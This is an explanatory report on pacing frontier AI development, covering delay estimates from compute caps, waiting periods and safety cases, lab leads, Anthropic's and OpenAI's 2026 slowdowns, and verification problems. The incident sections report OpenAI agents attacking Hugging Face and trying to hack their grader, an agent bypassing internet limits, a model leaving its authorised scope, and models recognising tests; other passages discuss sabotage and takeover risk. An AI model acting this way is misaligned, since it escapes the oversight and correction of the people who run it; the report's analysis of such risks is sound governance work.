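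Whether a rule protects existing labs from competition depends on its details. A rule that limits only the most capable models, whoever makes them, leaves smaller companies free to catch up, while one that freezes everyone's relative position or gives existing labs exclusive licences protects those labs from newcomers. A government could also require the largest labs to wait longest. Lifland expects disputes over how governments would use the power to block dangerous models, but he supports giving it to them because he trusts companies even less to weigh the public's interests against their own.

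### A lab that leads, one that is level and one that trails

The case for slowing alone depends mostly on how much of the lab's work its rivals would replace, and whether researchers would use the extra time to make AI safer. If rivals would replace nearly all of the work, slowing alone achieves little beyond any signal it sends. A delay only postpones the danger if researchers don't use the time. The arguments about China, overhang and cartels matter more for a slowdown by a whole country or industry than for one by a single lab.

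A leading lab has the most to gain from slowing, because it can delay the frontier. If it is six months ahead and slows by six weeks, the most capable model in the world arrives six weeks later, as long as no rival overtakes it. The lab should spend those weeks on protections that would take at least as long to obtain later, and save enough of its lead for when more capable models make alignment research more productive and mistakes more dangerous. Its promise to stop at the right moment is a weak reason to wait. It could strengthen that promise by publishing the conditions for stopping and letting outsiders check them.

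A long pause by one lab alone does little to delay the frontier if its closest rival is nearly level with it. If the lab leads by two weeks, a six-week pause delays the best available model by at most two weeks. Irving's conditional pause suits this lab best, because the rival can match it without falling behind. The pause it offers should be short and easy to verify, so that the lab loses little if the rival refuses.

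A trailing lab can't delay the frontier by slowing down, but it has the weakest safety reason to race. Catching up would pressure the leader to cut precautions, so it would make the world safer only if the leader were so careless that another lab winning would be better. The trailing lab can still make its models less likely to escape or be stolen, and do safety research on models close to the frontier. Its strongest reason to hurry is commercial, and it shouldn't present that as a contribution to safety.

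## How much time does each kind of slowdown buy?

A leading lab that starts a training run six weeks late may delay the frontier by much less than six weeks, because its researchers keep working in the meantime. Forecasters' estimates of the delay from different measures range from two or three days to about a year. These estimates all come from arithmetic or simulation, so they are better for comparing measures than for predicting dates.

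### Slower compute growth

Suppose, as an illustration, that a lab's training compute grows fivefold a year and its algorithms become three times as efficient. Its effective compute then grows fifteenfold a year. If the lab halves its compute growth to 2.5-fold, effective compute grows only 7.5-fold, so after a year the lab has half as much as it would have had. At the original pace, effective compute doubles in

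ln 2 / ln 15 ≈ 0.26 years,

so the lab is about three months behind. It falls another three months behind with each further year of slower growth. If it returns to fivefold growth, it stays three months behind but falls no further.

The faster algorithms improve, the sooner the lab makes up the missing half and the shorter the delay. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) estimates algorithmic progress at about 3.5-fold a year. Anthropic estimates that effective compute grew 35-fold a year between 2018 and 2024, which would imply sevenfold algorithmic progress a year if compute itself grew fivefold. Some forecasters think the current rate of algorithmic progress is near tenfold.

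| Algorithmic progress a year | Growth in effective compute a year | Delay after one year |
|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 15-fold | 3.1 months |
| 3.5-fold | 17.5-fold | 2.9 months |
| 7-fold | 35-fold | 2.3 months |
| 10-fold | 50-fold | 2.1 months |

These figures assume that algorithms improve at the same speed however much compute the lab has. In practice, researchers need compute to test their ideas. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* presents a model in which halving the growth rate of compute also halves the growth rate of AI's time horizon, the length of task it can complete. By that reasoning, the lab in the example would make only about seven months of progress in a year and fall five months behind instead of three.

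The paper acknowledges that this assumption is open to dispute, because it rules out AI that keeps improving itself without more chips. A single lab can also copy methods that better-equipped rivals discover, so three months is probably the better estimate for one lab and five months for a whole industry.

Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* predicts that growth will slow anyway, because investors will want to see returns before they spend more and each tenfold increase in compute adds about a year to the time between starting a project and releasing a product. If compute only doubled each year while algorithms improved threefold, a lab that stopped adding compute would be about four and a half months behind after a year.

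### How the AI Futures Project estimates delays

Most other measures leave a lab's chips in place, so their effect depends on how much AI speeds up AI research. The AI Futures Project simulates this speedup to forecast when AI will reach milestones such as the full automation of coding. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) introduced an upgraded version of the simulation.

In the simulation, human researchers, AI and compute for experiments together produce better algorithms, and each improvement is harder to find than the last. Better algorithms and more training compute make AI more capable, so it does more of the research. The forecasters estimate how much delay a restriction causes by comparing when AI reaches the same milestone with and without it.

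Lifland gives the results for the measures in Amodei's November essay. The two milestones are AI that fully automates AI research and AI that can do nearly all white-collar work.

| Measure | Delay to automated AI research | Delay to automated white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 14-day waiting period, kept up throughout | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| 60-to-90-day waiting period from January 2027 | About 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months |

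By contrast, postponing one pretraining run by six weeks delays dangerous capabilities by only two or three days.

All of these are medians, and Lifland stresses that the figures for the longer waiting period come from wide distributions. The 2025 version of the simulation forecast full coding automation about three to five years later than the previous version, largely because the forecasters lowered their estimate of how much AI speeds up research before fully automating it. A waiting period works by reducing that speed-up, so if the forecasters have estimated it wrong again, the delays in the table will be wrong too.

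### Why does a six-week training delay buy only days?

During the six weeks, the lab keeps improving its algorithms and may receive more chips, so it can complete the postponed run faster. In the example above, effective compute grows by about 37 percent in six weeks. A run that would have taken four months then takes just under three, and finishes about ten days late instead of 42. Later models can make up more of the loss, because they also build on research that the delay didn't interrupt.

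Lifland thinks the simulation slightly underestimates the delay. One possible reason is that the AI Futures Model usually multiplies all past training compute by the current efficiency of algorithms. A new algorithm then improves the AI as though the lab had used it from the start, whereas a real lab has to spend compute on training before it benefits. If the next important advance required a new pretraining run, the lab would lose more than a few days.

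If the estimate is right, other work makes up for about 94 percent of the six weeks. Amodei expected Anthropic's continuing experiments to recover much less than that. Both can be right, because the next model may arrive weeks late even if dangerous capabilities arrive only days late. The delay may also be worthwhile for other reasons, such as giving the lab time to set up security for the model's weights before they exist.

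### Waiting periods and Amodei's legal proposal

A 14-day waiting period is a third as long as Anthropic's training delay, but it applies to every new frontier model and slows the process by which AI improves itself. Suppose a new model makes a lab's research *k* times as fast as the previous one did. A lab that waits *L* days before using it completes work in that time that would have taken *L*/*k* days with the new model. It therefore loses

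*L*(1 − 1/*k*) days.

If *k* is 1.5, a 14-day wait delays the lab by a little under five days, and a 75-day wait delays it by 25. If the new model barely helps with research, the lab loses almost no time.

Häggström's simpler calculation assumes that AI would escape human control after six more generations of Claude and that no progress would happen during the waits, which gives a delay of 6 × 14 = 84 days. He considered this generous to Anthropic, because there may be far fewer than six generations left. But research does continue during the waits, with older models. If each generation made research 1.5 times as fast, the delay would be only 28 days, which happens to match Lifland's four weeks.

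The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, published in August, points out a political advantage of such rules. They have the greatest effect if AI speeds up research dramatically, which is also the most dangerous case. People who doubt this will happen have less reason to object, since they should expect the rules to have little effect. Labs would also probably release models to the public before using them in their own research, which would give outsiders more time to react.

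Under the law Amodei proposes, a qualified agency could substantially lengthen the initial wait of 60 to 90 days. The rule would apply to frontier models with "significantly greater capabilities", so a lab might avoid it by improving its models in many small steps and arguing that none was significant. Lifland's estimate generously assumes that the rule covers every incremental improvement.

It also assumes a start in January 2027, which is very unlikely for a law. Wiblin, in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, thinks an AI bill has a reasonable chance of getting the 60 Senate votes needed to overcome a filibuster. But President Trump strongly opposes pacing. Overriding his veto would take 67 votes in the Senate, where the Democrats will have 56 seats, and 290 in the House, where they will have at least 250. Labs could adopt the rule voluntarily sooner, but Anthropic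 has committed only to 14 days.

### Research compute caps

Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, roughly estimate that a 15 percent cap on the compute a lab spends on capability research, starting in January 2027, would delay the intelligence explosion (a period in which AI improves itself very rapidly) by a year. This is the longest delay the AI Futures Project has estimated for any of these measures, but Larsen and Dean still think it most likely wouldn't be enough to prevent an AI takeover.

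In their example, a lab spends 64 percent of its compute on capability research and 19 percent on serving customers. To meet the cap, it would have to cut its compute for capability research by more than three quarters. Progress would slow by less than this, because researchers would still find better algorithms, which would partly make up for the missing compute. In a modified version of the AI Futures Model, a tenfold cut in research compute slows progress about sixfold, with an 80 percent range of 3.5 to 8. If smaller cuts follow the same pattern, the lab would progress about a third as fast, so six months of progress would take about a year and a half.

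A cap set as a percentage becomes looser as a lab grows. If the lab triples its compute every year, then after about 16 months a 15 percent cap will allow more research compute than the lab originally used. Westover (2026) suggests in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now* that research could instead be limited to 10 percent of what the lab spent on compute at the end of 2026. Another alternative is a cap that rises at an adjustable rate. In *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?*, the Substack writer felipecalerof prefers adjustable limits to an absolute pause because nobody can predict exactly when the extra time will be most useful.

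The think tank IFP proposes shifting a lab's resources only after automated AI research passes a threshold for severe risk. The lab would then have an incentive to use more of its compute and staff to serve customers and develop applications.

A lab could evade a cap by, for example, paying another company to generate training data or learning from the work its models do for customers. The AI Futures Project would forbid both. It also proposes that labs spend at least 70 percent of their compute on customers and 25 percent on safety research, leaving at most 5 percent for capabilities. Labs would have to publish the results and most of the code from their safety research. If a lab secretly used its safety compute to improve capabilities, its rivals could then use the discoveries for free. But labs may keep their best methods out of safety experiments to avoid revealing them, which would make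 the experiments less relevant.

Someone also has to check how the lab uses its chips. Larsen and Dean propose that labs log every job, classify it as capability research or something else, and publish totals that an independent auditor verifies. Waiting periods need similar records because a lab could otherwise run the forbidden model on unmonitored chips, as Lifland (2026) argues in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*.

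Caps and waiting periods also slow AI at different stages. The AI Futures Project expects a fixed percentage cap to cause most of its delay while AI is still relatively weak. A rule that AI research may use only models at least nine months old would allow faster progress at first but slow it more later. The project thinks time is more valuable later, because mistakes are more dangerous then and more capable AI can help with safety research. Time gained early is more valuable if rivals can easily steal a lab's models, since the lab can use it to improve security before it has very dangerous models to protect.

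### Checkpoints tied to safety evidence

A lab can also promise to halt development whenever it can't convince outside auditors that its next model is safe. It would do this with a safety case, an argument that the model won't cause harm or escape control. There is no delay if the auditors accept the argument, but the delay could last for years if nobody can produce a good one.

In August, the AI Futures Project's best guess at the ideal regulation was a version of this. A checkpoint slows a lab only when slowing reduces risk, and it rewards safer methods as well as slower ones. For example, if a model tried to sabotage its successor, the lab would have to withdraw the model and fix the problem, whereas a compute cap would let the lab keep using it.

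The project also showed how hard it might be to choose a limit. In one of its examples, regulators allow each of three companies about a 1 percent risk of irreversible AI takeover per month. The combined risk over a year and a half is roughly 40 percent. The project called this enormously high, but a full-speed race in the same example would carry a 75 percent risk.

By November, Westover was arguing on the project's blog that labs shouldn't rely on safety cases yet. Nobody knows how to argue convincingly that a model capable enough to be dangerous is safe, so auditors would have to make judgements without a principled basis while companies pressed them to say yes. He expects that auditors would likely end up approving dangerous development. Even perfect checks on whether a model is safe to deploy wouldn't address the risk of someone stealing the lab's algorithms. A lab that plans to stop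 only just before development becomes dangerous may also find that stopping takes longer than it expected.

Westover's view is compatible with the August proposal, which warned that the method needs more preparation and competent assessors. For now, he would prefer a cap on research compute or a six-month wait before labs use new models in AI research. These rules don't require anyone to estimate the chance of a catastrophe, so auditors can enforce them sooner. But they would also slow a lab that had made its models safe.

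### How large are the leads?

A lab that slows alone loses roughly as much of its lead as it delays its own progress. On Lifland's estimates, Anthropic's 14-day rule would set it back two to four weeks relative to a rival that used AI as much in its research but didn't wait. According to Tech Trenches, Amodei estimated that Anthropic was several months ahead before it delayed Mythos. A lab with that lead would stay ahead under the 14-day rule, and perhaps under a 60-day wait, but would almost certainly fall behind if it alone adopted a 15 percent cap.

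The United States' lead over China limits how much it can slow down without an agreement. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* cites Epoch's finding that Chinese models have trailed the frontier by about seven months on average. The article adds two months, a personal estimate, because American labs often keep their best models private for longer.

American labs also have far more compute. Anthropic alone spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as the Chinese labs MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026). ChinaTalk cites an IFP estimate that the leading American labs' sixteenfold advantage should give them a lead of about 13 months. Chinese labs recover about half of that through distillation, which means training their models on the outputs of American ones. They also benefit from published research, cheaper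 training data and theft.

If American labs slowed down, Chinese labs would probably slow down too, because they would have fewer new models to learn from. The AI Futures Project puts the current American lead at four to eight months but thinks China would need about a year to catch up if the United States halted completely. A 60-to-90-day waiting period would cause a delay of up to five months, so American labs would probably stay ahead. The year's delay from a 15 percent cap would use up most or all of the lead.

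Better protection against distillation should increase the American lead. But Chinese progress would then depend less on American models, so each month of slowdown would use up closer to a full month of that lead. Anthropic says its new defences have cut the data that distillers collect by 90 to 99 percent, though it expects attackers to find ways around them.

Mowshowitz reports that Amodei also thinks the American lead leaves room for reasonable precautions. Mowshowitz believes the lead is larger than Amodei does, particularly because he doubts China would push the frontier much further after catching up.

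### What is the time for?

Besides time for public debate, Amodei wants time for labs to align their models and build safeguards, and for outside evaluators to confirm that the labs have done so. He hopes for "an extra year or two" for this work.

His legal proposal would provide much less than that at first. Even a 90-day waiting period delays the later milestone by only about five months. By simple proportion, a one-year delay would require a waiting period of about seven months, so the agency in his proposal would have to lengthen the initial period considerably. A 15 percent cap on research compute might provide the year at once, but only if enough labs adopted it.

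The amount of safety work matters as well as the number of months. In another of Larsen and Dean's examples, a lab cuts capability research from 64 to 19 percent of its compute and raises safety and other non-capability research from 4 to 11 percent. By the same rough scaling as before, capabilities would advance about 2.6 times more slowly, so the lab would have about seven times as much compute for non-capability research at each step in capability. A waiting period alone doesn't guarantee any increase in that compute, though Anthropic's version exempts safety work.

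Lifland expects it to take many years before researchers know with high confidence how to align superintelligent AI, even with AI helping them. Larsen and Dean therefore want governments to use the year a cap would buy to set up a more durable system, such as an international agreement. The AI Futures Project estimates that such an agreement could buy years and potentially decades, while American regulation alone could buy at most a year or so.

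## What happened when labs did slow down?

Anthropic and OpenAI have both slowed down for safety reasons, usually for weeks or a few months. In most cases the lab withheld a finished model or stopped one kind of training while other work continued. Neither lab announced that it would buy less compute.

| Slowdown | What stopped | What continued | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's first Claude, 2022 | Release | Research inside the company | About six months |
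| Anthropic's Mythos, 2026 | General release | Use by selected outsiders | February to June |
| OpenAI, August 2026 | Some training of its latest models | Other training | Two weeks, and longer for its largest planned run |
| OpenAI, September 2026 | Training and evaluation of its most capable models | Safety and security work | From late September |
| OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Astra | Release planned for October | Work on later versions | Version 6.2 was out by late November |
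| Anthropic, November 2026 | The next pretraining run and some releases | Smaller experiments and sales of current models | At least six weeks |

### Two models that Anthropic held back

Amodei said at the Council on Foreign Relations that Anthropic had delayed releasing its first Claude model by roughly six months because the technology was so new that the company wasn't sure how safe it was. Anthropic already had the model when OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, but didn't release Claude until March 2023.

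Without the six-month delay, Claude would have come out in about September 2022. Even if it would have become as popular as ChatGPT did, Anthropic's caution postponed popular chatbots by only two or three months, because ChatGPT was available for the rest of the delay.

Anthropic was in a stronger position in 2026, when it released Mythos only to selected outsiders. Models of this kind are good at finding software flaws, which helps both the defenders who fix them and the attackers who exploit them. A limited release gives defenders a head start until attackers can get a similar model elsewhere. Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks* cites an Epoch AI estimate that freely downloadable models trail the best closed ones by about four months. If the gap is similar for hacking skills, a four-month wait gives defenders nearly all the head start that one lab can provide.

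By June, there was less reason to restrict one company's models. The US government flagged some of Anthropic's models as dangerous that month because users could bypass their safeguards. According to Fortune (2026), Anthropic replied that the software flaws its models found this way were minor, and that rival models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find them without a bypass. Dozens of security executives signed a letter calling the ability normal for any model that writes secure code. An analyst told Fortune that Amazon, which supplies Anthropic with compute but also develops its own models, would not suffer much if the leading lab had a setback.

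According to Tech Trenches, Amodei thinks holding back Mythos probably lost Anthropic much of its lead of several months. The lead might have shrunk anyway, because Anthropic was short of chips that spring and might have struggled to serve a large new model to everybody even if it had considered the model safe. Mowshowitz says more generally that Anthropic sometimes accepts a commercial cost to do the right thing and sometimes doesn't, and that circumstances sometimes leave it no choice in ways that aren't obvious.

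### OpenAI's pauses after incidents

In July 2026, a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, which had nothing to do with their task, and tried to hack the system that graded them. OpenAI then spent two weeks pausing some of its reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model attempts tasks and is rewarded for success. The paused training was meant to prepare OpenAI's latest models for release, according to Axios's *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). OpenAI also kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold until 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026).

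Anthropic had smaller incidents of its own. In August 2026, it announced in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* that it had paused its riskier reinforcement learning for several weeks.

OpenAI made a much broader pause in September, after an agent in training got round the limits on its internet access. It stopped training and evaluating its most capable models to work on safety and security, according to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). In OpenAI's essay of 30 November, Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, write that the pause came at "a real competitive cost". They don't say how large the cost was, and the claim supports their argument for standards that would bind their competitors too.

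OpenAI also dropped the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra for safety reasons, according to Dagens PS's *Anthropics prospekt innehåller både risker och krav på nya modeller*. Reuters reported that the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests. Mowshowitz's *AI #196* mentions that OpenAI had released Astra 6.2 and Sol 6.2 by late November. Customers therefore waited only a month or two longer than planned for a new version of Astra.

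OpenAI's pauses are good evidence that a leading lab will stop valuable training when its own systems misbehave, but weak evidence that it would take the harder step of stopping because of what a future model might do. An incident makes a pause easier to justify, but also easier to end, because the lab can restart once it has repaired its controls. OpenAI decided for itself when it had repaired enough. METR investigated the Hugging Face attack but did not check that training had stopped.

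### What Anthropic delayed in November

Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* reports that Anthropic's November delay was not a response to an incident or to a credible concern that one had occurred. Amodei said the company had raised the safety and security standard it required before training its next generation of models.

Anthropic had already moved dozens of technical employees to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, mostly from the teams that run its models or make them more capable. It was now moving more than 100 others, including some senior technical leaders. It also set up highly restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models, to make the weights and its research methods harder to steal.

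Reassigning the staff may slow Anthropic more than the change of date. The forecasts of a delay of only two or three days assume that research continues, so they would be too low if many of the researchers are working on something else.

Anthropic reported finding and fixing more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. The count alone is a poor measure of how much safer the company is, because one serious flaw can matter more than thousands of trivial ones. Amodei said AI-driven searches were finding similar numbers across the industry.

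Anthropic postponed the launch of some models while it improved its tools for detecting misuse, and it delayed full internal use of one advanced model to test it further, according to UA.News' *US company Anthropic delays AI model training by six weeks*. Its existing models stayed available, as Rojas (2026) notes in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*.

Anthropic's models write much of its code and increasingly do its research, including safety research. *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) quotes the company's prospectus, which warns that a misaligned model could undermine that work or introduce weaknesses into the training of later models. The 14-day waiting period gives staff some time to notice this before the new model affects the next one.

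Amodei thinks even this short wait prevents the tightest form of recursive self-improvement, in which a new model starts improving the next one immediately. The software developer Manton Reece similarly argues in *Today's AI safety posts* (2026) that the wait would stop AI from improving itself without anyone reviewing the results.

Amodei called a six-week delay substantial in an industry where the leading American labs are often only a few months apart. Six weeks is about half of a three-month lead. He also said that Anthropic might extend the delay if the safety work hadn't produced good enough results by January. But the length of Anthropic's lead may limit how long it can wait, regardless of how the safety work is going.

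How much that work achieves will also depend on the resources it gets. In a sample week in July, about 6 percent of the compute Anthropic used for AI research went to safety (Wang and Soni, 2026, *Anthropic warns AI may pose ‘existential risks to humanity’ in IPO filing*). A new figure for December would be better evidence of a change in priorities than the start date of the next training run.

### What Anthropic told its investors

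In its public prospectus, filed five weeks before Amodei announced the delay, Anthropic warned investors that caution might make its models improve more slowly than those of less careful rivals, Yeni Şafak reports. Anthropic added that other companies might not take similar precautions, leaving risks it could not fully remove by itself, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday*.

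More than 80 percent of Anthropic's revenue in the previous quarter came from models less than six months old. Wang and Soni describe a draft prospectus in which the company said that new models drive its revenue and that a "continuous and overlapping cadence" of releases is part of staying at the frontier. If Anthropic released nothing for six months while its rivals carried on, all its models would be at least six months old, and models that old now bring in less than a fifth of its revenue. The same delay would cost Anthropic much less if everyone stopped releasing models, because customers would have nothing newer to switch to.

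Mowshowitz concluded from the prospectus that Anthropic would accept embedded evaluators unilaterally but would adopt the other pacing measures only if the whole industry did. He also read recursive self-improvement as the core of Anthropic's business plan, since the company claimed that without it, it would lose to its rivals.

The November announcements went further than he expected. Anthropic unilaterally postponed a training run, held back models and imposed a waiting period. But his reading still fits the more demanding measures. Anthropic adopted a 14-day wait by itself but left the 60-to-90-day wait to legislation, which would also bind its competitors.

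The prospectus and the November steps conflict less than they seem to. Companies use a prospectus to warn investors of what could go wrong, so a warning that safety might slow Anthropic down is compatible with a decision to slow down. Anthropic's legal form also allows that decision. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) explains that, as a public benefit corporation, Anthropic must balance its shareholders' financial interests against both the interests of people its conduct affects and its stated purpose of developing AI responsibly.

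Anthropic had faced a similar charge of inconsistency in September, when it released Claude Opus 5.5 ten days after Amodei's first essay on pacing. According to Dagens PS, the company replied that the essay was mainly about models that could fully automate AI research, which it expected to be possible soon, and that existing safeguards were inadequate for those models. The November training delay fits that explanation because it affects the next generation. But under the same explanation, Anthropic can keep releasing models as long as it judges that none can fully automate AI research.

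Investors disliked the call for pacing at first, and AI shares fell sharply after the September essay. Anthropic's expected valuation fell from $2 trillion in mid-August to roughly $1.5 trillion in late October, though slower growth and falling prices for AI could explain that drop on their own. Its shares later began trading at a valuation above $2 trillion, according to The Tech Portal. A public commitment to pacing evidently didn't prevent Anthropic from raising a lot of money, but this doesn't show how investors would treat a lab that released nothing for a year.

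### Can anyone check that a lab has slowed down?

Customers can see when a lab stops releasing models, but not when it postpones a training run, because labs don't normally publish their training schedules. Amodei announced in late November that Anthropic had postponed a run planned for that month, and outsiders can't easily confirm the original date or rule out an ordinary delay, such as chips arriving late. The 14-day wait is at least as hard to observe because it concerns employees' use of a model inside the company.

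Wendy Hall, a computer scientist who advises the United Nations on AI, told the BBC that some of the autumn's warnings from AI researchers might be "PR and marketing" as Anthropic and OpenAI prepared to sell shares on the stock market.

Amodei's September plan began with a way to check such claims. Each frontier lab would host embedded evaluators from an independent organisation such as METR. They would verify that the lab kept its safety commitments, report incidents and help assess the alignment of finished models and the training process. Amodei compares them to the supervisors that regulators sometimes place inside banks. The evaluators could look at the original training plan, read the logs of large computing jobs and ask staff what they were working on.

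Anthropic has since begun working with embedded evaluators, and OpenAI has promised to admit them. But according to Mowshowitz, the labs are not giving evaluators everything employees can see, because even a well-meaning lab has trade secrets to protect. This is a serious gap for a training delay, because the schedule and design of the next model are among a lab's most valuable secrets.

Written reports are easier to produce and to game. Mowshowitz doubts that anyone could write requirements for a risk report that an unwilling company would struggle to meet. He says Anthropic itself wrote one safety framework to comply with California's AI law, SB 53, separate from the policy it actually uses.

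Even evaluators with full access would find it easier to confirm that a lab had waited than to confirm that waiting had made its next model safer. Anthropic acknowledges that its models may recognise when someone is testing them, which it calls a "significant limitation" on its ability to assess their safety. Evaluators working on site have the same difficulty.

### Did other labs follow?

Support for pacing spread quickly. Before Amodei's September essay, 1,224 employees of frontier labs had signed an open letter on being able to pace AI, and OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed it, as Mowshowitz reports in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. When the essay appeared, Altman agreed that labs needed to pace the frontier and promised to match the commitment on embedded evaluators. *Pacing the frontier* (Reece, 2026), from a software developer's blog, records his reply and calls the agreement a big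 step because Altman and Amodei agree on little. Elon Musk, whose company makes Grok, also supported Amodei.

Actual slowdowns spread much less. When OpenAI paused its most capable models, its rivals did not pause with it. Anthropic released Opus 5.5 that same week. Google announced Gemini 4 Argon on 30 September, and by late November users also had Google's new Gemini Neon, which was getting remarkably positive feedback. The companies had presumably prepared these releases for months, so the releases are not evidence that anyone sped up to exploit OpenAI's pause.

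Meta had also delayed a model. Its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, cited safety and security concerns but implied that the industry as a whole did not need to slow down, according to ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026).

It's hard to trace any of these slowdowns to another lab's example. OpenAI's August pause came before Amodei's essay, and its September pause followed an incident in its own training. The strongest evidence of imitation is Altman's promise on embedded evaluators, which he explicitly made in reply to Anthropic's. That fits Amodei's account of a race to the top, at least for a practice that requires little sacrifice from a lab.

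Some analysts told Reuters in September that no leading lab would slow down if doing so risked giving its rivals an advantage. That claim was too strong, since OpenAI had just paused its most capable models and said the pause had hurt the company. A weaker claim, that no leading lab will slow down for long while its rivals continue, is consistent with everything the labs have done.

### What OpenAI wants now

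Altman and Brockman published their essay a few hours after Amodei's second one. In it they did not promise to match Anthropic's training delay or its 14-day wait, though OpenAI had had little time to consider either. They complained that they were increasingly making important safety decisions without knowing whether other labs worked to comparable standards, and gave the September pause as an example.

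OpenAI still considers it imperative to build smarter AI. Altman and Brockman want to limit how far superintelligence may exceed human intelligence, and to raise that limit as safety methods and human abilities improve. Before passing each threshold, a lab would have to show that its safeguards were sufficient. At the first threshold, the main question would be whether people could still monitor what the model was doing. Altman and Brockman would rather never build superintelligence than build it in a way that gives up human control.

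They would measure capability partly by perplexity, which describes how well a model predicts the next word of a text. If the model gave the *N* words that actually came next probabilities of *p*<sub>1</sub> to *p*<sub>N</sub>, its perplexity is

exp(−(ln *p*<sub>1</sub> + … + ln *p*<sub>N</sub>)/*N*).

A model that gives each correct word a probability of one eighth has a perplexity of 8, the same as if it were choosing among eight equally likely words. Lower perplexity means better prediction. OpenAI has published how its models' perplexity has improved and wants other labs to do the same.

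Perplexity has weaknesses as the basis for a speed limit. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, admitted that it is hard to compare between labs and misses improvements from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning, according to Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas*. A lab could therefore stay within a perplexity limit and still make its models more capable in later training. OpenAI also calculates its figures with internal code, so outsiders can't verify them.

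Diario TI adds that the proposal names no one to check that labs respect the limits, includes no penalty for breaking them, and gives governments no specific role. Amodei, by contrast, wants public agencies or licensed testers to be able to block training and deployment. According to Reece, Amodei worries more about how fast AI advances, while Altman and Brockman worry more about how much smarter than people it should become. Landymore (2026), in *Sam Altman Says He’s Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*, mocks Altman for wishing that somebody would restrain a technology his own company builds. This is a little unfair, since OpenAI had paused its best models two months earlier, but its essay does leave the decision to pause again to the company itself.

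### What stands in the way of a joint slowdown?

In October, Altman described to OpenAI's staff three pacing proposals that the industry had discussed. The Information's *OpenAI’s ‘Pacing 2.0’ Problem* predicted that the company would discover how difficult it is to pace AI, let alone to get every frontier lab to agree on a method.

Competition law is one obstacle to a joint slowdown. In the United States, the Sherman Act of 1890 forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and when competitors agree to produce less, courts usually condemn the agreement without weighing its benefits. A safety motive is a poor defence. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), the Supreme Court refused to let a professional body ban competitive bidding on the ground that it would lead to dangerous structures. Labs that agreed to train models more slowly could face a similar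 challenge, though a court might be more lenient about a shared testing standard.

Competition law is much less of a threat to a lab that slows alone, because the lab makes no agreement with its rivals. An offer to pause if named rivals do the same is riskier, because the Federal Trade Commission has acted against companies that publicly invited a competitor to stop competing. Congress could remove the risk by requiring the slowdown or exempting it from competition law. The second step of Amodei's plan, in which companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, may depend on Congress doing so.

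On 29 September, President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a voluntary agreement, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a committee of each company's board, according to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026). Amodei welcomes the accord and says it recommends steps similar to embedded evaluators. But none of these provisions limits how fast a lab may train models, and nobody can enforce the accord in court.

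Trump vowed the same day never to "stifle" AI, and a few days earlier he had said the United States would not put on the brakes. His administration is also in open conflict with Anthropic, the company asking most loudly for pacing. In February, Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology after it refused to let the government use its models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. The Department of War then designated the company a risk to its supply chain. A district court largely sided with Anthropic in August, but an appeals court upheld the designation in September, and Anthropic has asked for a rehearing.

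The dispute makes a partnership on pacing harder, although it is not about pacing. The government moved against Anthropic's models in June, which suggests that it is willing to restrict a particular model it considers dangerous, even though it opposes a general limit on speed.

China is the remaining difficulty. In September, the American and Chinese governments agreed to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents and to hold talks. The channel could help each government respond to an accident, but it doesn't limit either country's training runs.

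Some Chinese observers distrust Anthropic's call for a slowdown. In June, the company published a report on recursive self-improvement and called on the major labs to slow down or temporarily pause. Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026) pointed out that Anthropic had reportedly filed for a stock market listing at a valuation of nearly $1 trillion only days before. This is an academic view, and the Chinese government may not share it.

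China would have a reason to hesitate even if it believed Anthropic was sincere. Mathur reports that American models are generally 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. If both countries advanced at half their present speed, China would need 12 to 24 months to reach American labs' current level. An equal slowdown would therefore preserve the American advantage and make it last twice as long. Chinese negotiators would probably ask for something in return, such as safety research results or access to the chips that Amodei wants to keep from China.
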